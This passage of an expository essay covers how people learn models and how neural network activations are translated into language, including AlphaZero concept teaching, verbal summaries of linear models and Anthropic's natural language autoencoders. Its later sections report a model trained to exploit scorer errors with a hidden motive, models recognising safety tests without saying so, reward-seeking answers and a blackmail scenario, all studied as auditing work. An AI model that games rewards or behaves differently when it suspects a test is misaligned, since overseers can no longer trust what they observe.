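Other psychologists objected that the questions may have been too strict. Shanks and St John (1994), in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems*, argued that a fair test must ask about the information people used, and must be as sensitive to it as the task itself. Someone might run the factory partly by remembering that 700 workers had been a good choice when the output was 5,000 tons. They could easily say this if asked, but would do badly on questions about a general rule, because they had never learned one, consciously or unconsciously.

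Researchers have also studied how people learn to combine several cues, which is close to learning the coefficients of a linear model from examples. In *Insight and Strategy in Multiple-Cue Learning* (2006), Lagnado, Newell and colleagues had people predict an outcome from four partly reliable cues. Earlier studies had suggested that people could do this well without knowing how they did it. Using new measures of this knowledge, the researchers found that participants accurately understood both the cues and how they themselves used them. Unstated knowledge may therefore be less common than the factory experiments suggest, and the same caution applies to the finding that people recognised peaks and valleys without naming them.

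Some relations are also easier to describe than others. According to *Communicating Compositional Patterns*, people break complex curves into simpler parts, and find it harder to convey a curve in words if it can't be broken up this way. For example, a listener could sketch one curve from "a steady rise with regular waves", but an irregular curve might take a paragraph to describe. This could explain why people who understand a model can often describe it. Simple parts make a function easier both to understand and to describe, even if understanding and describing don't depend on each other.

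### Chess ideas without names

Those experiments used rules that the researchers already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people ideas that the researchers had found inside a neural network and could not easily name. The network is part of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that combines it with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself.

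The researchers represented each concept as a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer of the network. These numbers work like a linear model's coefficients and give each position a score. The researchers looked for lists, preferably made up mostly of zeros, that scored the positions in AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves higher than those in worse sequences.

The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero did better on new positions after studying examples of the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that matched patterns in human games as well as they matched patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

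Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts each. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, without any names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
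|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a square where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but it drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences. Several moves later, White could therefore give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost the game without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four positions before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

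Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, so a slightly easier set of positions in one test could have changed the results a lot, though the researchers assigned positions to the two tests at random. The first test and the solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with players this strong, who routinely look for unusual ideas.

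A comparison group could have helped to settle this. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than the chosen ones. They did not test random positions on grandmasters. Michie's ultra-strong criterion also requires a comparison with people who have only studied the data.

The lesson contained no verbal explanation, but the players could think in words, and the researchers asked them to write down their thoughts. One grandmaster explained that a queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. So the players may have used language to learn the concepts. Still, the study suggests that a teacher doesn't have to put a concept into words before somebody else can learn it. The researchers had trouble describing the concepts themselves, and admitted that it wasn't clear exactly what the positions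 for one of them had in common.

The test counted AlphaZero's own moves as the right answers, so it was also a kind of forward simulation. After the lesson, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in about half of the new positions, all of which the researchers had selected to illustrate concepts the players had just studied. This is some evidence that people can learn part of what a network does from examples, but matching it on half of these selected positions falls far short of being able to predict the network in general.

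It is also unclear how well the method would work for other models or other people. The grandmasters could interpret each example using decades of chess experience, whereas a clerk with no medical training might study 12 patients and the model's predictions for them and learn very little. The grandmasters also couldn't check how AlphaZero would have replied to their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies, so that players can find out why AlphaZero didn't choose their solutions.

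## What does a verbal summary of a simple model keep and lose?

People can learn a good deal about a model without words, but a patient or customer who receives a prediction often gets a sentence or two with it. For a linear model, a short program can write those sentences, and anyone can check exactly what they leave out.

### From contributions to a sentence

The program first needs something to compare the patient with, such as the average patient. If the average age in a clinic is 50 and the average BMI is 27, the blood pressure formula's average prediction is 90 + 25 + 27 = 142. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the average. For the 30-year-old with a BMI of 25, the contributions are:

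- age: 0.5 × (30 − 50) = −10
- BMI: 1.0 × (25 − 27) = −2

Adding these to 142 gives 130, the same prediction as before. The program then sorts the contributions by size and puts them into a template:

"The predicted blood pressure is 130, compared with an average of 142. An age of 30 (average 50) lowers the prediction by 10, and a BMI of 25 (average 27) lowers it by 2."

This version loses nothing. A reader who knows that the model is linear can divide 10 by the 20-year gap to get 0.5, do the same for BMI, and work back to the 90. Shorter versions lose more:

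| Explanation of the 130 | What a reader can still work out |
|---|---|
| "Age lowers it by 10 and BMI lowers it by 2." | The average prediction, but not the effect of one more year |
| "It is low mainly because of age, and slightly because of BMI." | The direction and order of the contributions |
| "It is low because of age." | The direction of one contribution |

"Age lowers the prediction" is also easy to misread. It is true of this patient, who is younger than average, but the formula adds half a unit for every year of age. "Being only 30 lowers the prediction" would be clearer.

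Whether the program writes that age raises or lowers the prediction also depends on the average age used for comparison. In a student clinic where the average age is 25, the same patient would still get a prediction of 130, but the program would write that age raises it by 2.5. Both explanations are correct, but a reader who saw only the short versions might think they came from different models.

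### When a few features can't stand for the rest

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, define a measure called coverage for explanations that mention only some of the features:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{total size of the contributions mentioned}}{\text{total size of all contributions}}$$

The sizes are absolute values. For the 30-year-old, a sentence that mentions only age covers 10/12, or 83%, of the total. If a model had 1,000 features with contributions of equal size, naming three of them would cover only 0.3% of the total, and covering half would take 500 names. The program would also have to choose the three arbitrarily, because no feature would contribute more than any other.

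That choice could reverse the reader's impression. Suppose 506 features each raise a prediction by one unit and 494 each lower it by one, for a total of +12. The program could name three features that raise the prediction or three that lower it. Either sentence would be accurate but would cover only three of the 1,000 features. In the KDnuggets essay, Lipton doubted that template sentences would be faithful to a large model, partly because the evidence can be spread this thinly.

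A good short description is sometimes possible even when coverage is low. "Each of the 1,000 features lowers the prediction by the same small amount" is complete, although it names no feature. If most of the features were genes that affect one hormone, the program could name the hormone. A short description is harder to write when the contributions differ and follow no pattern that people have a word for. Lipton points out that people sometimes choose even a linear model because it can learn from more features than anyone could consciously take into account. In such cases, there may be no explanation that is both simple and sensible.

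Lipton also warns about features that have a large coefficient but take the same value 95% of the time. If the blood pressure formula also added 20 for patients on dialysis, and 5% of patients were on dialysis, a program that ranked coefficients would rank dialysis first for every patient. Ranking contributions would work better, because dialysis would contribute +19 for a patient on dialysis and only −1 for anyone else. But contributions are still calculated from coefficients, so a reader can mistake them for causes just as easily.

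### Tables, graphs and text compared

A sentence about a prediction can also leave out how wrong the prediction might be. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, found that standard regression tables similarly obscure this uncertainty, even for experts. They asked 257 academic economists about a linear model of an outcome Y with one feature, X. The coefficient was about 1 and the constant was close to zero, so the average outcome was positive for almost any positive X. Individual outcomes varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about 29.

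One question was how large X would have to be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive outcome. On a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so X has to be about 1.645 × 29, or roughly 47. Other economists saw a model with more scatter, for which the answer was about 82. Soyer and Hogarth's 2010 working paper, *Econometrics and decision making*, gives the percentages who answered with a number below 10:

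| What the economists saw | Less scatter | More scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Regression table | 72% | 67% |
| Regression table, graph and standard deviation of the errors | 61% | 41% |
| Graph only | 3% | 7% |

The table contained everything needed for the calculation, but most economists seem to have looked only at the coefficient and how precisely it was estimated. Many still did so when they also had a graph. Those who had only the graph could see the scatter of the individual data points. They also finished faster, though many complained that they didn't have enough information.

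Only 9% of the economists invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for the profession. But the low response rate can't easily explain such a large gap between formats, because the researchers assigned the formats in rotation down alphabetical lists of names. In later experiments, Zhang, Heck and colleagues also found that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes (*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*).

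None of the economists received a summary in words. Soyer and Hogarth suspect that words could make matters worse, because papers often call an effect "strong" when it is only statistically significant. The template sentence about blood pressure also omits how much patients' real pressures vary around the formula's predictions. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If the formula predicts 150 for one patient and 130 for another, the first will actually have the higher pressure in only about 83% of such pairs. Listing more contributions in the sentence wouldn't tell a reader this.

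In one study, hospital staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read a description of a baby's measurements than when they saw graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested 40 doctors and nurses from a neonatal intensive care unit. They saw about 40 minutes of recorded measurements, either as graphs or as a description by two experts that left out medical interpretation, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. The staff were equally fast with both formats, yet most said they preferred the graphs.

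van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the comparison with 35 staff and 24 new cases, and added descriptions written by a computer program. A person's score for each case was the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. Choosing one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones, for example, gave 1/2 − 2/13 = 0.35. The average scores were 0.39 with the experts' text, 0.34 with the computer's text and 0.33 with graphs. The experts' text was significantly better than either alternative when the researchers compared them in pairs, while the computer's text and the graphs were about equal.

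So words alone don't explain the advantage. The experts left out false readings, such as the sudden drop when a probe falls off, and concentrated on obvious changes. The program also looked for false readings and trends, but the experts' descriptions were longer, grouped related measurements, and read more like a story. A graph that experts had cleaned up in the same way might have done just as well, but nobody tested one.

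The three clinicians who wrote the descriptions for the second experiment also decided in advance which actions were appropriate, so they may have unintentionally emphasised the changes that pointed to those actions.

These results are consistent with those from the economists. The economists had to judge how much individual outcomes varied, which is easy to see in a scatter plot. The hospital staff had to find the few changes that mattered among several noisy lines, and the experts had already done part of that work. A graph of individual patients would work well for showing how uncertain the blood pressure predictions are, while a sentence might be better for telling a busy nurse which feature is unusual.

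### How much is "considerably"?

When a program writes "age lowers the prediction considerably" instead of giving the number −10, readers may disagree about what "considerably" means. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with words for probability. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person is fairly consistent in how they use such words, but different people use them differently. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

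The differences can be very large in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of people without medical training. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. The pooled average for "rare" was 10%. Under the European Commission's guidelines for drug labels, "rare" describes only side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, so a typical reader might overestimate the risk by a factor of 100 or more.

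Publishing definitions of probability words doesn't help readers much if they have to look them up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, which define these words officially. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5% to 20%. For each sentence, participants gave the range they thought the writer had in mind. An answer of 1% to 15% would match the official range by 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. The average match was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed each word in brackets. A link to the definitions, or a box that appeared when people pointed at the word, made much less difference.

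Surprisingly, the match was only 66% even with the answer in brackets. Some people may have trusted their own sense of the word, or their own view of the event, more than the numbers beside the word. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people have even reversed the intended order of some terms.

A logistic regression whose sum is −2 gives a probability of 12%, and the same problems arise if a program describes that as "unlikely". Words for contributions may be even less reliable, because they don't refer to a fixed scale such as 0% to 100%. The simplest remedy is to keep the number, as in "considerably (by 10 units)". Patients might welcome this. Andreadis and colleagues reviewed the preferences of 12 groups, and in 10 of them most people preferred numbers, alone or alongside words.

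### Language models as narrators

Templates are repetitive, and someone has to decide in advance what they will cover. A language model can instead write its own description from a model's outputs. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), in *VERBA*, tested whether such descriptions contain useful information. They paired models that had similar accuracy but often disagreed on questions such as whether a patient has diabetes. One language model was given a sample of cases with both models' answers and described how the two differed. A second language model was given this description and some new cases with one model's answers, and had to predict the other model's answers.

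In the main comparison, the paired models disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases. An overall score of 80% is unimpressive, because the second language model could get 75% to 80% by ignoring the description and copying the answers it had been given. The disagreements are more informative, because copying would get all of them wrong. A predictor that relied only on the patient's features would get half of them right. With only two possible answers, its prediction would always match one of the two models, and the researchers ran the test in both directions and averaged the results.

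The researchers also tried giving the first language model the internals of the models it was describing, meaning the coefficients of the regressions, the rules of the trees, or the weights and structure of small neural networks. These were the results on the diabetes data when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the descriptions:

| Correct predictions | All cases, without internals | All cases, with internals | Disagreements, without internals | Disagreements, with internals |
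|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | 79% | 81% | 58% | 58% |
| Decision trees | 82% | 91% | 54% | 77% |
| Neural networks | 81% | 81% | 55% | 63% |

Without internals, the descriptions did little better than 50% on the disagreements. They did better on a blood donor dataset with only four features. Scores for regressions there ranged from 64% to 72%, depending on the language model. The researchers don't report how well the second language model did with no description, so it is hard to know how much the descriptions helped.

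Internals helped most with trees, probably because a tree's rules are already close to sentences. It is less clear why coefficients helped so little, since anyone who has them can calculate a regression's output exactly. Part of the reason may be that the instructions called for the ranges of feature values in which two models gave different outputs, and such ranges suit trees much better than linear models.

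Suppose one linear model flags patients when their BMI plus half their age reaches 55, and another when their BMI plus three tenths of their age reaches 45. The models disagree about BMIs between 33 and 35 at age 40, and between 25 and 27 at age 60. At age 50 they agree at every BMI. No single BMI range describes where the models disagree, but one sentence is enough to state both rules.

Doda and colleagues also created disagreements by corrupting a single feature in one model's training data. Descriptions of the resulting regressions led to correct predictions on 67% to 96% of the disagreements, perhaps because a difference caused by one feature is easier to put into words. One overall score from this experiment is lower than both of its component scores, so the results table may contain an error. All the language models in the study date from 2024, and current ones might write considerably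 better descriptions.

A description that reads well may still be inaccurate. Feldhus and colleagues asked ten people with training in computational linguistics to predict how BERT would classify film reviews and news articles. Participants saw each text with an explanation based on integrated gradients. The explanation was a heatmap that coloured the important words, a template sentence, or a passage written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had been given every word's numerical score.

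| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct predictions | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews, ease of understanding (out of 7) | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News, correct predictions | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News, ease of understanding (out of 7) | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest to understand on both tasks, but on news their predictions were slightly less accurate with these explanations than with the others. GPT-3.5 sometimes named words that had hardly mattered, and it once changed "good premise" to "bad premise". On film reviews, it also tended to treat a negative score, which means a word counts against the predicted label, as a negative opinion of the film. The template couldn't make these mistakes because it only copied words and scores.

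GPT-3.5's lead on film reviews may also come partly from hints in its explanations. The researchers removed the predicted label and close synonyms, but a reader who learns that the reviewer enjoyed parts of the film can still guess the label without learning much about BERT.

Participants using the template did better on texts where its coverage was above average, with accuracy of 92.2% for film reviews and 84.6% for news. But participants using heatmaps, which show every word, also did better on these texts. High coverage may therefore mainly reflect that a few words determined the classification, which makes it easy to explain in any format.

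### Asking for what the sentence left out

A single sentence leaves things out, but in a conversation the reader can ask for them. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, built a system in which a language model receives a user's question, chooses one of 11 functions, runs it, and puts the result into words. One function returns a prediction, and another finds changes that would alter it. If the 30-year-old asked what would happen at a BMI of 22, a system like this could run the blood pressure formula and answer 127 instead of guessing from an earlier explanation.

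Thirty people with no special expertise used this system and an older one, TalkToModel, to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Both systems had the same model and explanation tools, but TalkToModel interpreted questions with a specially trained parser and answered with templates. People got 92.1% of the questions right with the new system and 59.0% with TalkToModel. They also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with the new system.

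Both systems used words, so the experiment can't show whether words are better than graphs or tables. It shows that a better way to ask questions and get answers can make the same explanations much more useful. In a separate test, 91% to 94% of the new system's replies were faithful to what the tools returned. Nguyen and colleagues stress that they didn't check whether the tools' explanations were faithful to the diabetes model, so a system like this could accurately repeat a misleading explanation.

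The researchers supplied the questions in the study, but a patient would have to think of their own. Someone who has been told that "age lowers the prediction" may have no reason to ask what the prediction will be in ten years. If they asked, they would learn that it rises to 135 if their BMI stays at 25.

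## How well can the internal numbers of a neural network be translated into language?

A short program can put a linear model's contributions into sentences because each one belongs to a named feature, such as age. The activations inside a neural network have no names because no designer decided what any of them would stand for. In a language model, each layer computes a long list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Describing activations in words requires finding the words and then a way to test whether they are right.

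### Labels for single units

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the method. GPT-4 read passages that produced high activations in a unit and wrote a label for what they had in common, such as "legal clauses". A second model, called the simulator, received the label and a passage and predicted the unit's activation for every token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

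Here is an invented example for a single short passage:

| | they | flew | to | Paris | in | May | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "capitalised words" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Predicted from "places and dates" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

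The last label gets a perfect score although its predictions are too high, because correlation is unaffected by scale. "Capitalised words" scores higher than "names of cities" here, but it might do badly on a passage full of people's names. A label's score therefore depends on which passages the researchers choose.

Only about 1,000 of the units in GPT-2 XL, or 0.3%, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Bills and colleagues noted that the labels were often too broad. The simulator may also have predicted the units' activity poorly even from good labels. Superposition is another reason for low scores, because no short label fits a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Later researchers have applied the same method to the features that sparse autoencoders extract, which more often respond to only one thing.

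Feldhus and Kopf point out that high scores are hard to interpret too. The simulator is another opaque language model, and it may predict the activations well because it is good at spotting patterns, even if the label is poor. Some researchers instead change the activation and check whether the original model's output changes as the label would suggest. This test can catch labels that are right about when a unit is active but wrong about what it does.

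### Replacing part of a network with descriptions

If descriptions captured everything that mattered about a set of units, the network should still work after the units were replaced with their descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on part of a language model in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They first trained a transcoder, a wider imitation of one of the model's components in which only a few units are active at a time. An automated system wrote a description of each unit. A language model then predicted each unit's activation from its description and the surrounding text, and the rest of the network ran on these predictions instead of the calculated activations.

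The network became worse at predicting text by about as much as if they had replaced the transcoder's entire output with zeros. Their summary for the research group EleutherAI, *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, reports similar results with a sparse autoencoder. They concluded that the descriptions would need to be more detailed.

Small errors in many descriptions can add up, even if each one looks fairly accurate when tested separately. Suppose a transcoder has 10,000 units, of which 50 are active for a given token. A simulator that finds all 50 but wrongly activates 1% of the others will add about 100 false activations, twice the number of real ones.

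Labels such as "legal clauses" may still be useful to a person who wants a rough idea of what a unit responds to. But nobody could recover a unit's exact behavior from its label, just as nobody could recover the blood pressure formula from the sentence "it is low because of age".

### From numbers to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The method describes all the activations for one token at one layer together, instead of one unit at a time, and its training includes recovering those numbers from the description.

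The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the original list. Training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the verbaliser's description of it, $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt, and the double bars mean that the squared differences are added up over the list. If the list is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), for example, the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

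The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is the same kind of measure as the linearity score for surrogate models:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average list, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the lists had an average squared distance of 0.4 from $\bar{h}$, an average error of 0.08 would give a score of 0.8.

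The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments without preparation, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given pieces of text and asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This preparation gave reconstruction scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and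 0.8. A penalty also kept the descriptions from straying too far from ordinary text.

Even readable text might hide information, for example in the order of its bullet points, that the reconstructor could use but no human reader would notice. To test this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The score fell much more when they compressed a description into two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those changes also take out information.

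### What the descriptions revealed

Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, descriptions of its activations at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled up the difference between the outputs, and added it to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended it with "mouse" or "house". Some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

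An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, and in the Russian case even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. This didn't prove the cause, but it led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

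Anthropic also uses the method to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on the company's website. In the destructive-action test, the model's written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test.

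These percentages can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe whether the model took the situation for a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the percentages moved in the right direction. They fell when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, though some of the differences were within the noise. They rose when the researchers adjusted the activations towards those the model has when told it is being tested, and fell when the researchers adjusted them the opposite way. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something real. But the researchers flagged a conversation if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested that the model suspected a test, so the percentages depend on how many tokens they chose. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed fewer signs that the model recognised a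 test than its written reasoning did.

In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. It did this in dozens of strange ways, including putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with access to the descriptions found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without the descriptions. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not the motive behind them.

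### Accurate reconstruction and false sentences

The descriptions contain many false statements. In an example from Anthropic, the verbaliser presented the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the couplet prompt, which did not contain it. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check claims against the original texts. They found that false claims were common and that their rate stayed about the same throughout training, while the reconstructions improved.

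This can happen with the two-unit blood pressure network, whose activations were 3 and 1 for a 60-year-old with a BMI of 30. Suppose a verbaliser describes them as "an overweight smoker of about 60", and the reconstructor outputs 3 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect, even though the network has no information about smoking. The reconstructor may have learned to ignore the word "smoker". If the verbaliser adds the word for every older patient, the reconstructor may even learn to use it as a sign of age. Deleting the word would then make the reconstruction worse, although the patient has never smoked.

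Something like this seems to occur in the real system. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. These differences were too noisy to determine whether a particular sentence was true.

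A high-scoring description can also omit something important. A score of 0.7 means the description does not convey 30% of the variation in the activations. The description could leave out an internal feature that accounts for only 1% of the variation with almost no effect on the score, even if that feature determined what the model did next.

The researchers found two better guides to accuracy. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that did not. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. People most want to use the method to learn about the model's plans or suspicions, but it is unknown whether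 the patterns hold for claims about those.

The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also warn that a description covers what the activations at one point encode, and can't show what algorithm the network follows or how its layers work together.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

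A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can add information from its own training that was not in the activations. If the model under study has just processed "United States" and the verbaliser mentions the dollar, the activations may have contained information about the currency, or they may have contained only "United States" and the verbaliser added the dollar.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined this problem in two older methods that answer questions about activations. LIT trains the verbaliser for the task, while Patchscopes inserts activations into an untrained model. Using questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, the researchers compared both methods with the same model when it simply read the original text and saw no activations:

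| Correct answers, on average | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better overall than a model with no access to the activations, so the evaluations couldn't show that a verbaliser had learned anything about the other model beyond what it had read.

The researchers also trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary language model. The language model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. So a verbaliser could get most of these answers by working out the original text and using its own knowledge. When the researchers designed a task in which the verbaliser knew things that the model being interpreted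 didn't, the verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge.

This study didn't test natural language autoencoders, which receive no question that could give the verbaliser a hint. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their evaluations too, and that they use those evaluations only to compare verbalisers with one another. The investigation of the model with the hidden motive has a similar weakness. That model's training data included a fictitious study that listed the scoring program's errors, and the verbaliser began as a copy of the model, so its own weights may have contained information about the study. Learning about the motive would still be useful to an auditor, but its appearance in a description doesn't prove that the activations contained it at that moment.

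Interventions are more convincing. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted the edit into activations and added these to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while random changes had less effect. The edited text didn't mention which numbers to give, so the edit probably changed something the model used to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

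### Training a model to describe itself

The verbaliser in these systems usually begins as a copy of the model it describes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether this gives it an advantage. They took internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, and trained several models to describe what activates them. The training examples came from existing automatic labels. Another language model then judged how well new descriptions matched the labels of features held back from training. As a harder test, the researchers also had the models describe ordinary lists of activations, and scored the descriptions by simulation, as Bills and colleagues had done:

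| Source of the descriptions | Match with labels, out of 100 | Simulation score for ordinary activations, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The advantage that the researchers call "privileged access" may simply depend on whether the describing model uses a similar arrangement of internal numbers, though the term might suggest something like introspection. The table supports this more modest reading, since Llama 3 8B did as well as the model itself despite being a different model. The larger model scored only 12.6 on ordinary activations, but did much better after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and the smaller model's.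 The similarity is still a good practical reason to start from a copy.

The labels used for training contain errors. When the researchers tested them by simulation on the held-back features, the labels scored only 43.3 out of 100, slightly below the trained model's own descriptions. Another of their tasks used no labels. They gave the model the phrase "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how the answer changed. A copy of the model then learned to predict the results of such replacements, and again did better than other models. Such a prediction is a weaker kind of description, because it covers the effect of replacing the activations rather than their meaning, but anyone can check it by running the experiment.

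### An opaque translator

All of these methods use one network to describe another, and nobody fully understands either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can't tell which activations led to which sentence, and the verbaliser might add inferences that the model under study never made. Rudin's objection to surrogate models also applies, since a reader can't tell which sentences are wrong.

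Researchers who use these methods can reply that people can check a claim without understanding how somebody arrived at it. Anyone could see the faulty Russian training examples once the descriptions had suggested looking for them. In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method that traces the effects of internal features supported this.

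This reply applies only to claims that somebody can test. People also trust instruments they don't understand after comparing their readings with known values, but we have no known values for whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. The checks on those percentages show that they rise and fall as they should, but not that any particular percentage is correct.

Simpler tools don't fully avoid the problem. A sparse autoencoder does little more than add up weighted activations, so it has less opportunity to add information that isn't there. But its output is a set of numbered features, and a person or another language model still has to work out what each one stands for. It may also miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. An opaque translator seems acceptable as a source of hypotheses, which is largely how Anthropic says it uses its own, but it would be a poor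 basis for certifying that a model has no hidden motives.

### New words for unfamiliar features

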